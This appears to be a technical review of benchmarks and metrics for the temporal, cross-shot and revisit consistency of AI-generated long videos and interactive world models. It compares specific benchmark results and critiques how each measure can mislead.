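Zhang and colleagues checked the metrics on their artificial videos of moving shapes. In each 30-second video, 20 shapes enter one after another, and each takes about 10 seconds to cross the screen. They damaged between 0% and 50% of the shapes. Each damaged shape slowly turned into a different one and also either became a star for half a second, suddenly appeared in the middle of the picture or vanished from it.

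The spike rate matched the share of damaged shapes almost exactly (*R*² = 0.995, where 1 would mean every measured share equalled the true one). Endpoint drift rose from 0.096 with no damage to 0.254 with half the shapes damaged. The VBench score barely moved, probably because it describes the whole frame, which changes constantly as shapes come and go.

Plain shapes are much easier to detect and follow than players in a crowded penalty area, so the metrics are unlikely to be this accurate on realistic videos. Even with no damage, endpoint drift was 0.096, although the shapes only changed position. A real person who turns around changes far more, so part of the drift in realistic videos must be legitimate. Scores for real footage would show how much, but the published comparison covers only generated videos.

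### Results at 5, 15 and 60 seconds

Zhang and colleagues then tested video models on 100 prompts about animals, pedestrians, football matches and driving. These are some of the results:

| Model | Length | Spike rate | Events per 100 s | Endpoint drift | VBench subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 (1.3B) | 5 s | 25% | 11.0 | 0.338 | 88.09 |
| SANA-2B | 5 s | 19% | 7.2 | 0.304 | 94.10 |
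| MiniMax H3 | 5 s | 14% | 4.4 | 0.267 | 94.65 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 5 s | 13% | 4.9 | 0.252 | 93.92 |
| Kling 3.0 | 5 s | 14% | 5.0 | 0.249 | 94.52 |
| MiniMax H3 | 15 s | 19% | 4.7 | 0.334 | 92.73 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 15 s | 16% | 4.3 | 0.331 | 92.07 |
| Kling 3.0 | 15 s | 17% | 3.7 | 0.300 | 93.56 |
| LongLive | 60 s | 46% | 8.4 | 0.450 | 97.98 |
| Helios | 60 s | 29% | 9.1 | 0.370 | 94.33 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 60 s | 34% | 11.0 | 0.476 | 94.16 |

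LongLive has the highest VBench score of all the models, above the commercial models' five-second clips, but it also has the highest spike rate, 46%. Its videos have the lowest dynamic degree in the test, which may have raised its VBench score. Among the five-second clips, SANA-2B scores as well as the commercial models on VBench but worse than each of them on all six DynSC-Eval metrics.

MiniMax H3, Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 allow the best comparison between lengths, because the same models made both the 5-second and the 15-second videos. Sudden inconsistencies were no more frequent in the long videos, averaging 4.2 per 100 seconds compared with 4.7 in the short ones, although the rate rose slightly for MiniMax H3. But the share of subjects affected rose from 14% to 17%, since a subject on screen longer has more time for something to go wrong.

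Endpoint drift, however, rose for all three models, by 26% on average, while the distance between neighbouring moments rose by only 3%. This pattern fits slow drift, in which each step is about as small as before but there are more steps.

Even so, drift grew much less than video length, which tripled. Much of the distance from the starting appearance arises in the first few seconds. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that, for every system they tested, similarity to the first frame fell by about the same amount in the first five seconds, as the subject began to move, and the systems differed only after that. The increase in distance after those first seconds is probably a better sign of drift than the total.

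The change between 15 and 60 seconds is harder to determine because different models made the one-minute videos. LongLive is probably much smaller than the best commercial systems. Wan 2.1 is a fairer comparison because it has the same number of parameters as LongLive. Its 5-second videos had more sudden inconsistencies per 100 seconds than LongLive's 60-second videos, but fewer subjects were affected and there was less endpoint drift. This matches the pattern in the commercial models, though Wan 2.1 and LongLive differ in more than the length of their videos.

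DynSC-Eval would still give a frozen video a perfect score on all six metrics, because a frozen video has no sudden inconsistencies and no drift. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on only the short-term metrics, its dynamic degree fell from 92 to 85, which suggests that it had learned to slow down the motion. Adding long-term metrics to the training goal prevented this.

A consistency score therefore needs a measure of motion beside it. The usual one, dynamic degree, relies on optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames. Zhao and colleagues warn that dynamic degree can count changes in a subject's appearance as movement, so a video that drifts badly could score high for motion. They use tracking strength instead, which avoids this error.

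### Other ways to measure drift

Many papers measure drift by comparing the quality of the beginning and end of a video. *Frame Context Packing and Drift Prevention in Next-Frame-Prediction Video Diffusion Models* (2025) proposed this formula:

drift = |*M*(first 15% of frames) − *M*(last 15% of frames)|.

Here *M* can be any quality measure, such as sharpness or amount of motion. *MovieRoll* (November 2026) still uses it. *Reward Forcing* (2025) instead cuts a one-minute video into 30 clips and takes the standard deviation of their image quality.

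Such measures can show that a video becomes blurry, but they reveal little about identity. If one woman gradually turns into another and both look equally sharp, the measured drift is zero. Comparing only the start and end of the video also misses a bad stretch in the middle. A standard deviation across clips includes the middle but ignores the order of the clips, so a steady decline can get the same score as harmless ups and downs.

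*LongForcing* (2026) keeps the frames in order by scoring one per second against the average of the first five, which gives a curve that shows when the decline begins. *In-Distribution Forcing for Long Video Generation at Test Time* (2026) measures colour shifts by comparing the range of hues in the first and last frames. That works well if the whole picture turns purple, but one jacket changing from red to orange would hardly affect the score. The paper also reverses the scale, so a higher "color drift" score means less drift.

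*Inferix* (2026) uses Video Drift Error, which measures relative changes. It adapts the mean absolute percentage error, a forecasting measure that expresses each error as a percentage of the true value and averages the results. *Inferix* doesn't give a formula for the video version, but by analogy, a fall in sharpness from 80 to 72 would count as a drift of 10%. Lower scores are better, and sharpness, motion, visual appeal, background and subject each have a separate version.

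Percentages make it easier to compare qualities that have different scales. However, if the measure works as the analogy suggests, a video that is blurry from the start and falls from 40 to 36 would get the same 10% as one that falls from 80 to 72. These drift scores don't measure the video's initial quality, so researchers usually report overall quality as well.

Zhao and colleagues measure more directly how well a subject keeps its appearance late in a video. They compare the subject in each frame with the subject in the first frame, then average the similarity over the last 20 seconds of a one-minute video. This average leaves out the similarity scores of earlier frames and any comparisons between neighbouring frames. In the 5-degree example, averaging over the last third of the frames gives 0.61, while the VBench formula gives 0.90.

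This makes a large difference in practice. At 60 seconds, Reference Forcing beats LongLive by 0.23 points out of 100 on VBench-Long. On similarity over the last 20 seconds, its lead is equivalent to 9.7 points, although that figure comes from only half of the prompts. The similarity measure works only for subjects who are visible in the first frame. Measuring anyone who appears later requires separate tracks like those in DynSC-Eval.

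### Judgments by models and people

A vision-language model can judge a video's consistency without any of these formulas. *Mode Seeking meets Mean Seeking for Fast Long Video Generation* uses Gemini-3-Pro to score videos from 0 to 100. The model must penalize swapped identities, sudden changes, gradual drift and static videos.

This judge's scores agreed with human opinion much more closely than VBench-Long's did. CausVid scored 39 points, and the best system scored 77. Across the seven systems, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the participants' ratings of consistency is 0.71, though seven systems are too few for a precise estimate.

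The instruction about still images seems to affect only extreme cases, so a video can contain enough movement to avoid the penalty and still be too static for human viewers. Participants rated InfinityRoPE's videos the most static, at 4.12 on a scale where the best system got 1.64. The judge still gave InfinityRoPE 69 points, more than it gave LongLive, which people found more consistent.

Zhao and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 and seven people the same questions about pairs of videos, each pairing Reference Forcing with a rival. On average, Claude found Reference Forcing more consistent in 71% of pairs, and the people did in 80%. But against Deep Forcing, Claude preferred Reference Forcing for consistency in only 39% of pairs, compared with 87% for the people.

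Stillness may explain this result too. The judge preferred Reference Forcing's motion in 99% of the pairs with Deep Forcing, so it may have seen Deep Forcing's videos as nearly static and therefore consistent.

The human answers are not necessarily better than the judge's. People preferred Reference Forcing to Deep Forcing in 87–90% of pairs on every question (consistency, motion, quality and overall). They may have decided which video they liked and then favored it on every question. The judge's answers ranged from 39% to 99%, so it at least distinguished between the questions. A fairer test of both the people and the judge would use videos with planted changes, such as a jacket that slowly turns orange while everything else stays the same.

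### The longest videos with scores

Most of these measurements cover a minute or less. *StreamAV-Bench* (2026) compares the sixth 30-second interval of a video with the first, which implies a length of three minutes. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) uses VBench-Long on videos of about 240 seconds. No other evaluation described above scores a whole set of videos this long on a standard benchmark.

Zhao and colleagues made much longer videos, but only as individual examples. They generated two-hour videos in one pass, each of which would take about 9,600 steps, and plotted how similar the subject and background were to the first frame. Both similarities stayed stable. They also made a 12-hour video, but they show only seven frames from it, one every two hours, and give no measurements.

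The longest continuous videos with any consistency measurement in these papers last two hours, and the longest with benchmark scores last four minutes. Longer evaluations may exist. The two-hour results are much weaker evidence than the four-minute ones because they come from a few examples the researchers chose. They show that a two-hour video can stay close to its first frame, but not how often it does.

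Similarity to the first frame is also a less suitable goal for longer videos. Over two hours, one would expect a character to change clothes or the sun to set, and the measure would count either as a loss of consistency. Reference Forcing uses only the first chunk as its reference, so it has no reference for a person who first appears an hour later.

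## Do characters and places stay the same across shots and scenes?

Films cut often, and nearly everything in the picture changes at a cut. A film may cut from a close-up of a man in his study to a church, then to the same man on a bus. Comparing neighbouring frames reveals sudden changes in continuous footage, but here it would count every cut as an error. Comparing each frame with the first doesn't help either, because the man on the bus should have the same face but a different background, pose and lighting.

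An evaluator therefore has to know which people, objects and places belong in each shot. Appearance alone isn't enough to determine this. If a program recognizes the man only by his looks and his face changes on the bus, it will take him for a new passenger and miss the error. *UEC-Bench* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by taking identity from the script. If the script puts the man in shot 3, the system identifies the figure in his role as him, even if he looks different.

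### From a script to a list of checks

He, Wei and colleagues (2026) built *EntityBench*, a benchmark of 140 episodes with 2,491 shots in total. They derived the scripts from existing productions and had a model rewrite them. The easy episodes average about 11 shots, and the 20 hard ones have 50 each. In the hard episodes, a character or object can be absent for up to 48 shots before it returns.

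Each episode has a registry that describes every character, object and location once, and a schedule that lists which of them should appear in each shot. In shot 1 of one episode, Victor sits in his study with round gold-rimmed glasses, a dark high-collared top and a blue and white teacup. The cup should next appear in shot 10, when he drinks from it. The prompt describes something only the first time it appears and then uses only its name, so the video system has to reproduce the cup in shot 10 without a new description. The prompt gives only the name for 69% of all scheduled appearances.

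The schedule's checks for shot 10 start with a detector, which searches five frames for Victor, his glasses, his top, the cup and the study, using their written descriptions. The program keeps the best cut-out of each, based on whether it matches the description, is sharp and is reasonably large. If the detector finds nothing, or the match is too poor, the item doesn't count as present. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scores the cut-out against the description. For characters, it also rates the face, hair, clothing and build separately.

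The program then compares shots using 21 metrics, three of which use embedding similarity. Two of these, one for characters and one for objects, average the vectors of all appearances of a character or object and measure how close each appearance is to that average. The third compares the last frame of a shot with the first frame of the next, but only where the script has the second shot continue the first, so it skips cuts.

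The other 18 metrics are Gemini's ratings, six each for characters, objects and locations. Gemini compares the most typical appearance with each of the others, judges whether both show the same thing, and rates their similarity overall and on four details. For locations, it compares whole frames, with instructions to ignore people and allow for different camera angles. Locations have no embedding score because the embedding would change depending on who was in the frame.

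A system that draws the same wrong person every time would score well in these comparisons. He and colleagues therefore include an appearance only if it scored at least 0.5 against the description, and they count any comparison involving an excluded appearance as zero. The final score is the score among included pairs multiplied by the share of pairs included.

### Two measures, opposite rankings

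He and colleagues tested three existing systems and their own, EntityMem, which creates a reference picture of each character before it generates any video. These are the results for characters:

| System | Embedding similarity | Same character, admitted pairs | Pairs admitted | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityMem | 0.737 | 68% | 60% | 41% |
| HoloCine | 0.751 | 54% | 43% | 23% |
| StoryMem | 0.792 | 72% | 31% | 23% |
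| CineTrans | 0.772 | 27% | 34% | 9% |

EntityMem ranks last on embedding similarity but first on the final score. In one episode about a blonde girl in a fur-collared coat, EntityMem and StoryMem had almost the same embedding similarity (0.88), but Gemini recognized the same girl in 71% of EntityMem's pairs and none of StoryMem's. He et al. conclude that embedding similarity is high for generic faces because they resemble each other.

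However, EntityMem's lead over StoryMem comes entirely from the share of pairs admitted. Among admitted pairs, StoryMem's characters are slightly more consistent. EntityMem is better at making characters fit their descriptions, but not at keeping them the same once they do. Both matter, since the description is part of the instructions, but leaving out Victor's glasses in every shot is a different fault from giving him a new face each time, and the final score doesn't distinguish between these faults.

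The embedding score also depends on how often a character appears. If any two appearances have a similarity of 0.5, each has a similarity of 0.79 to the average of four appearances but only 0.74 to the average of eleven. A recurring character is supposed to appear about four times in an easy episode and about eleven times in a hard one. The four systems' scores are 0.08–0.09 lower on the hard episodes, and the larger number of appearances could account for about half of that drop.

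The evidence that characters change more after a long absence is also weak. According to He and colleagues, consistency "degrades sharply with recurrence distance in existing methods". But Gemini's similarity rating falls sharply only for HoloCine, from 0.77 at a distance of one or two shots to 0.42 at 11–20 shots, and the second figure comes from just 15 pairs. Over the same range, EntityMem's rating falls from 0.74 to 0.67. CineTrans's rises from 0.37 to 0.60 and StoryMem's from 0.83 to 0.95, with ten pairs or fewer at the longer distance.

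Gemini looks reliable as a judge on this narrow task. Three researchers reviewed 200 samples, and Gemini's same-or-different verdicts agreed with theirs almost perfectly (0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Model judges agree with people far less on long texts, probably because the question here is much simpler. But the researchers saw the same cut-outs as Gemini, so their review doesn't measure how often the detector cut out the wrong person. That could happen when a description is vague. For example, the registry describes one of Victor's companions only as "woman with braided hair", which could fit several people in a crowd.

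Scoring against a schedule also misses anything the schedule doesn't list. EntityBench's presence score falls if Victor is missing, but it doesn't penalize a stranger sitting in his chair. If the schedule doesn't list the sofa, the sofa can change without affecting any object score. UEC-Bench is designed for such cases, like a plain sofa that becomes patterned in shot 6. It has 200 episodes of four, six or eight shots. Its agents list everything they can find in six frames of each shot, link the items across shots by their appearance and surroundings, and check each suspected error a second time.

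### When a coat is supposed to tear

Suppose that in scene 3 of a short film, Nora climbs over a fence and tears the left sleeve of her grey coat. A video system might produce the following:

| Scene | Script | Video | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nora arrives in her coat | Grey coat, undamaged | Correct |
| 2 | She waits for a train | Left sleeve already torn | Error, too early |
| 3 | The fence tears her left sleeve | Left sleeve tears | Planned change |
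| 4 | She eats dinner without the coat | No coat | Nothing to compare |
| 5 | She walks home in the coat | Grey coat, undamaged | Error, the tear is gone |
| 6 | A tailor mends the sleeve | Grey coat with a seam | Planned change |

A comparison with the first scene would give scene 5 a perfect score. In EntityBench, He et al. removed temporary states from the character descriptions, and Gemini compares each appearance with the most typical one. If the coat is torn for most of the film, EntityBench could instead wrongly mark the undamaged coat in scene 1 as inconsistent.

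Here, shots before the fence should be compared with an undamaged coat, and shots from then until the tailor with a coat torn on the left sleeve. The coat's other features should stay the same, so a torn brown coat in scene 5 would still be wrong, as would a tear on the right sleeve. Hu and colleagues don't count a change as an error if the prompt calls for it or allows it, or if camera movement, a new angle or a blocked view explains it.

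The mistake in scene 5 is realistic. Hu and colleagues mention a video model whose developers reported that objects could return to their earlier state after an action. Systems that reuse earlier frames as references are especially at risk, because a frame from scene 1 shows the coat clearly but in the wrong state. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to control this in *Complementary Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Consistent Long-Form Video Generation* by marking each element in a shot as required, excluded, optional or new, and choosing reference frames to match. In scene 5 the coat would be marked "required", but that label fits both the whole and the torn version, so the written guidance that goes with each frame would have to specify which one to copy.

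A script doesn't always show whether a change is an error. If scene 7 takes place a month later and Nora wears a blue coat, she may have bought it in between.

### Away for ten scenes, then back

*A²RD* (Do, Song and colleagues, May 2026) introduced LVBench-C, which tests this kind of return. A main character, object or place must be absent for at least ten scenes before it reappears, sometimes in a changed state. In one story, a diver prepares on a ship, dives and comes back on board. In another, a marathon runner's race number is out of sight for about nine scenes and must be the same when it reappears.

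A model followed these rules to write the scenarios, and the researchers reviewed some of them. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 120 in one place and 125 in another. Its count of 5,200 scene descriptions fits 125 scenarios, if three-minute scenarios have 24 scenes each, five-minute ones have 40 and ten-minute ones have 80.

Do and colleagues used 20 scenarios at three minutes and 20 at five to compare their own system, A²RD, with six others. All of them used the same video model, Veo 3.1, so the test compares ways of planning and remembering. One rival is ViMax, which Huang, He and colleagues introduced in *ViMax* (2026) together with a benchmark of its own. These are some of the automatic consistency scores, on a scale where higher is better:

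| System | Characters, 3 min | Characters, 5 min | Environments, 3 min | Environments, 5 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each scene generated separately | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| ViMax | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| VideoMemory | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| A²RD, parallel version | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| A²RD | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The scores hardly fall between three and five minutes, and several rise. But they are hard to interpret, because scenes generated independently still score about 0.3 and the metrics can't fully account for planned changes, as Do and colleagues acknowledge.

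They therefore added a model judge that works in three steps. It lists the visible differences between a scene and earlier scenes with the same character, object or place. It then classifies each difference as expected from the story or unexplained, and flags those that are both unexplained and obvious. The score is

consistency = scenes without a flag / all scenes.

In the example of Nora's coat, the judge should accept the tear in scene 3 and flag the undamaged coat in scene 5. The researchers checked some of the judge's output by hand and agreed with 80% of it. The judge is designed to ignore subtle errors, so its scores are closer to an upper limit on consistency than to an estimate of it.

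| A²RD | Characters | Environments | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96.7% | 91.8% | 95.0% |
| 10 minutes (ten scenarios) | 90.5% | 84.0% | 91.5% |

A five-minute video would have about 1.3 scenes with a flagged character, and a ten-minute video about 7.6, nearly six times as many. This doesn't necessarily mean six times as many mistakes, because if a character's hair changes in scene 60 and stays that way, the judge may flag every later scene she is in. The scenarios also differ between the two lengths, and Do and colleagues report ten-minute results only for their own system.

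The researchers were scoring their own system, A²RD, and the test favors it in two ways. First, A²RD uses a Gemini model to pick the most consistent of several versions of each scene, and the final judge is also a Gemini model. Second, A²RD can make up to six videos per scene, while its rivals normally make one. When the rivals got the same number of attempts in a test on one-minute videos, VideoMemory's average consistency score rose from 0.65 to 0.71, compared with 0.78 for A²RD.

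Human ratings support the ranking, but only for easier videos. Seven people rated 40 one-minute videos per system, made from VBench-Long prompts with a single continuous scene. On a scale from 1 to 5, A²RD got 4.89 for characters, 4.67 for objects and 4.52 for environments, compared with 4.40, 4.05 and 3.95 for VideoMemory. Do and colleagues don't report agreement between raters, because many videos had only two raters. Nobody rated the LVBench-C videos, so there are no human scores for whether characters stay the same when they return after a long absence.

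### How the benchmarks differ

Three more benchmarks cover long videos with changing scenes or events. Huang and colleagues built ViMax-Bench. Liu and colleagues built NarraStream-Bench to test a memory system for streaming video. A different team, also cited as Liu and colleagues, built LongAV-Compass, which evaluates sound as well.

| Benchmark | Cases | Length | What has to stay the same | Who judges |
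|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityBench | 140 | Up to 50 shots | Scheduled characters, objects and places | Embeddings and Gemini |
| LVBench-C | 125 | 3, 5 or 10 minutes, 24–80 scenes | Whatever returns after ten scenes or more | Automatic metrics and Gemini |
| ViMax-Bench | 35 | Medium and long stories, one with 13 shots | Characters and settings across scenes | Automatic metrics and people |
| NarraStream-Bench | 324 | 60 seconds in six segments | Characters and their features as the prompt changes | Automatic metrics and a model |
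| LongAV-Compass | 284 | About a minute | Identity, the course of events and sound | One framework for 11 systems |

Benchmarks described as "long" test memory in very different ways. In NarraStream-Bench, a character can be away for at most four segments, or 40 seconds. In LVBench-C, the shortest absence is ten scenes, or about 75 seconds, which is longer than a whole NarraStream video. In some LongAV-Compass cases, the user supplies a starting picture or video, so the reference is something the system didn't make. LongAV-Compass found failures that included identity drift, abrupt transitions between events and unstable sound.

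In the human evaluation for ViMax-Bench, people chose between ViMax's video and a rival's on consistency across scenes, faithfulness to the text and visual appeal. Their choices show which video they preferred, but not how many errors either one contains.

For every benchmark in the table except LongAV-Compass, the researchers also entered a system of their own and reported that it did best overall or on characters. Two teams tested ViMax, which provides a useful check on these reports. On ViMax-Bench, it has the top consistency score, 0.557, ahead of HoloCine's 0.527. But that version of ViMax used Veo 3.1, a commercial model, while HoloCine is open, so part of the lead may come from the video model. On LVBench-C, where every system used Veo 3.1, ViMax scored below VideoMemory on characters at both lengths.

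## Is a place the same when the camera comes back to it?

An interactive video world model starts from a picture of a scene and generates video piece by piece as the user moves through it with commands such as "forward" or "turn left". Most of these models build no 3D map of the scene, so when a kitchen leaves the view, the only record of it is whatever the model keeps from earlier frames.

Researchers test these models with revisits. If a user looks at a red kettle, turns to the window and turns back, the kettle should still be there and still be red. A subject that stays in view is easier to keep consistent, because the model can copy it from the last few frames. The user's path determines what should reappear, whereas an edited story has a script that lists what belongs in each scene.

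### What should the second view match?

Generated video can be compared with real footage of the same path, as in Revisit-Bench. The footage shows what the real place looked like when the camera returned, but it covers only the filmed route, and the light or the people in the street may have changed between visits.

The reference picture can also come from a recorded game world, as in MilliVid's LoopCraft data. A game can replay a camera path exactly and supply the correct picture for any position, including angles the model hasn't seen. But good results in a game may not carry over to real streets. Both kinds of recording are a fair reference only for things the model has been shown. If the model has to invent what is behind the camera, a kitchen that differs from the recorded one isn't an error.

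Using the model's own first visit as the reference works for any invented place and any route, but it doesn't provide an independent standard. A blank wall is easy to reproduce, a badly drawn room counts as correct if it is drawn the same way again, and there is no reference if the camera returns at a new angle.

Wu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Addressable Memory for Video World Models*, used the first visit as the reference in their benchmark LoopBench. The camera starts at A, goes to one or more other points and returns to A, and the score is the embedding similarity between the two views of A. They tested Matrix-Game 2, a small open model, with its standard memory and with their own system, WorldTrace. These are the averages for going to one other point and back, with 51 videos in each setting:

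| Length in chunks | Standard memory | WorldTrace |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.805 | 0.891 |
| 16 | 0.577 | 0.798 |
| 32 | 0.422 | 0.750 |

At 128 chunks, the scores were 0.251 and 0.698. Each chunk seems to last about three quarters of a second, so 128 chunks are about a minute and a half, and the table covers videos of 6 to 24 seconds.

Similarity seems to fall because of the time the camera spends away, and the number of other places on the route hardly matters. With standard memory and 16 or 17 chunks, the similarity was 0.577 for one stop, 0.627 for two and 0.599 for three.

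The standard memory holds only two chunks, so it no longer contains the first view of A when the camera returns after 16 chunks. A similarity of 0.577 may therefore reflect colours and a general style that carry over from one chunk to the next, without any record of A.

WorldTrace keeps a few older frames and also averages groups of similar ones. Averaging alone was no better than the standard memory (a mean of 0.576 across all routes, compared with 0.587). Keeping selected frames unaltered raised the mean to 0.715, and doing both raised it to 0.778. Averaging frames, like rewriting summaries of a novel, seems to lose details, in this case those that distinguish one place from another.

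### Three ways a similarity score can mislead

The camera may not return to the intended view. In one test, the model HY-WorldPlay reproduced the archway, steps and walls of a ruin, but the camera stopped turning too early. The last frame looked most like a view 24 degrees before the end of the turn. Comparing that frame with the intended view would count the missing part of the turn as forgetting.

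Picture quality may also have changed, and a loss of quality can raise the score. In *R2M-Bench*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) blurred a set of finished videos, and similarity on return rose from 0.452 to 0.550 on a standard measure of image structure, because blurry pictures have less detail that could differ.

This score, too, is higher when the camera barely moves, because the place stays in view if the camera hardly turns on the command "turn left". Gu and colleagues sorted one model's videos by speed, and the embedding similarity on return was 0.916 for the slowest group and 0.691 for the fastest.

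### Comparing a return with the rest of the video

R2M-Bench, which Gu and colleagues released in August 2026, accounts for stillness by measuring how similar two frames of the same video are when the camera has *not* returned. It has 100 starting pictures of indoor, urban, natural and abstract scenes. For each one, the camera goes out and back, moves and turns before returning, or travels round a closed loop. The videos are about 481 frames long, or roughly half a minute.

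A program searches the commanded path for revisits, meaning two moments at least a fifth of the video apart when the camera should be in nearly the same place and facing nearly the same way. For each revisit, it picks a baseline pair from the same video that lies a similar time apart but isn't a revisit. It also picks pairs of frames only a moment apart. If *s* is the average similarity of each kind of pair, the two scores are

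MemoryGain = *s*(revisit) − *s*(baseline)

NMR = MemoryGain / (*s*(short gap) − *s*(baseline)).

The Normalized Memory Ratio (NMR) is 0 if the camera's return to a place looks no more like the earlier visit than any other moment does, and 1 if the two visits are as similar as frames a moment apart.

Suppose model A's views have a similarity of 0.70 when the camera returns, against a baseline of 0.45, while model B's have 0.80 against 0.78. B's similarity is higher, but A shows more memory because it gains 0.25 over its baseline and B gains only 0.02. B's frames are all alike, so its 0.80 is almost no evidence that it remembered the place.

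The ratio can undo this correction. If frames a moment apart have a similarity of 0.95 for A and 0.81 for B, A's NMR is 0.25 / 0.50, or 0.50, and B's is 0.02 / 0.03, or 0.67, so B again scores higher. Gu and colleagues warn that the ratio becomes unreliable when the denominator is small. They average over videos before dividing, which should help, and advise reading NMR together with the gain.

They applied the scores to 11 measures of appearance, place, objects, geometry and the state of the scene. The table gives the overall NMR, each model's average rank if one uses raw similarity instead, and how much the picture moves:

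| Model | Overall NMR | Average rank by raw similarity | Motion (pixels per frame) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamX-World-Memo | 0.706 | 2.10 | 2.17 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.485 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 0.403 | 3.40 | 2.20 |
| Lyra-2 | 0.310 | 3.27 | 2.03 |
| LingBot-World-2-Fast | 0.141 | 5.37 | 2.48 |
| LingBot-World-Fast | 0.100 | 6.10 | 2.70 |
| SANA-WM | 0.016 | 6.47 | 1.31 |

HY-WorldPlay has the highest raw similarity, but its videos move least. The correction should penalize low motion, and HY-WorldPlay drops to second place once the baseline is subtracted. However, Alibaba's DreamX team built both the benchmark and the model that moves up to first. Even that model did much worse on closed loops than on the other two paths.

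For comparison, Gu and colleagues included WonderWorld, which builds a 3D scene and renders it. Its NMR was 1.51. A ratio above 1 makes sense because a 3D scene looks the same each time from the same spot, while frames a moment apart differ slightly as the camera moves.

Human ratings don't show that NMR is better than raw similarity. Six people rated 210 videos for consistency on return, and their ratings correlated at 0.594 with raw similarity and 0.547 with overall NMR. People may also find slow videos more consistent, but raw similarity was still ahead after a statistical adjustment for motion, camera control and path (0.221 versus 0.106, with overlapping margins of error). The raters agreed only weakly with each other (0.339 out of 1).

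The case for NMR therefore rests on its logic and its weaker correlation with motion. Among videos by the same model, the amount of motion had a correlation of −0.207 with raw similarity and 0.072 with NMR. The method doesn't solve the problem of inaccurate returns, because it finds revisits from the commands and not from where the camera went.

### Giving every model the same past

By the time a model returns to a place, it may have strayed from the camera path and its pictures may have deteriorated. *SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these problems from failures of memory, using 600 camera paths recorded through 33 scenes in a game engine. In the "continued" test, every model receives the same clean recording up to the last part of the final turn. The model then generates only the remaining two and a half to three and a half seconds, and a program compares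 its last frame with the recorded one.

In the "full" test, the model generates a whole journey from a single picture. The test has 60 such journeys, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores how well the view on return fits the first frame. Some journeys return to an earlier view, while others show the same place from a new position, for example when the camera moves down a street and then turns to face back.

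These scores measure whether the model shows the same scene. The two tests use different scales, so only their rankings can be compared.

| Model | Continued, seen view | Continued, new view | Full, seen view | Full, new view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | – | – | 0.947 | 0.770 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.929 | 0.699 | 0.907 | 0.717 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.884 | 0.754 | 0.857 | 0.633 |
| Happy Oyster | – | – | 0.833 | 0.637 |
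| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.769 | 0.569 | 0.683 | 0.243 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 0.775 | 0.557 | 0.390 | 0.413 |
| SANA-WM | 0.625 | 0.332 | 0.267 | 0.337 |
| Zing-World 0.5 | 0.801 | 0.663 | 0.193 | 0.213 |

Zing-World 0.5 ranks third of six when given a clean history but last in the full test, where it has to generate its own. It can evidently use earlier frames, so its failures in the full test probably come from straying or from decay before the camera returns. SANA-WM does poorly in both tests, as it did in R2M-Bench. Genie 3, a closed model from Google DeepMind, has the highest averages in the full test, but its lead over HY-WorldPlay on this question is within the margin of error.

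Si and colleagues also measured how much of the similarity comes from memory. On 48 of the paths, they gave the models the complete history, the last two seconds of it, or only the last frame. HY-WorldPlay's similarity to the correct view was 0.764 with the complete history and 0.587 with only the last frame. A model can therefore get most of its score by continuing in the same style. Across the six models, the complete history added between 0.079 and 0.273.

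The ranking for seen views depends on how one scores an incomplete turn. For the table, a program picks the recorded frame that best matches the model's last frame, within 30 degrees of where the turn should end. If every model must match the intended view, HY-WorldPlay falls from 0.929 to 0.847 and Matrix-Game 3 takes the lead with 0.881. The lenient rule measures memory better, but a user who asked for a full turn would care about the stricter one.

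New views were harder for the six models than seen ones, with average scores of 0.596 and 0.784 by the stricter rule. But the recordings before a new view last 17 to 33 seconds, compared with 3.5 to 8.5 seconds before a seen one, so the longer history could explain some of the difference. Si and colleagues don't report scores by how long the camera was away.

Increasing the angle between the old and new views of a target from 45 to 135 degrees lowered the similarity for five of six models, but by only about 0.03 on average across all six. The gap between seen and new views was much larger, at 0.19, which is another reason to suspect that the angle doesn't fully explain it.

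The full test has a weaker judge. When Gemini compared two videos on whether the scene was the same, its preference matched human reviewers' in 80% of pairs. Agreement was 62% when it compared them on geometry when looking back down a street. For that comparison, Gemini sees only two frames, taken from opposite directions, and has to work out whether they could show the same street.

Si and colleagues repeated both tests with 25 real handheld videos. HY-WorldPlay was again the best of the six open models in the full test. Matrix-Game 3.5 scored 0.943 for seen views and 0.100 for new ones, though only 11 videos had a new view.

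### Returning more than once

A place may look the same the first time the camera returns to it but not the next. In *WorldMemBench*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (October 2026) had the camera turn left and then back, up to three times, and compared each return with the original view. The benchmark has 200 cases in which nothing should change: 60 with people, 70 with objects and 70 with whole environments. They tested nine models on videos of about 20 to 34 seconds.

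HY-WorldPlay scored best on all seven measures of static memory. Its camera turned at least 30 degrees away in 99% of the environment tests and came back to within 30 degrees in 99%, so its lead isn't the result of keeping the camera on the same view.

A person, object or place that the program can't find when the camera returns gets a score of zero. This explains some very low results, such as 0.019 for faces in videos by Matrix-Game 3.5. In those videos, the program had usable evidence of a face after only 3.5% of the returns.

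In the test with three returns, the nine models' average scores fell on every measure from the first return to the third. Scores dropped by 0.229 for an object's appearance and 0.217 for faces. The camera also returned less accurately each time, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis using only videos in which it had properly left and come back. For environments, the similarity of the whole view still fell by 0.152, compared with 0.161 in all the videos. With a stricter limit of 15 degrees, it fell by 0.116. Inaccurate returns therefore explain some of the decline but not most of it.

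The results for people are less clear. For the eight models with enough evidence, the face score falls by 0.237 across all videos, but by 0.110 when only counting videos in which the program finds the person every time the camera returns. The smaller figure is probably too low because it leaves out videos in which the person disappeared, which is the clearest kind of forgetting. The larger figure includes people who were merely out of the frame.

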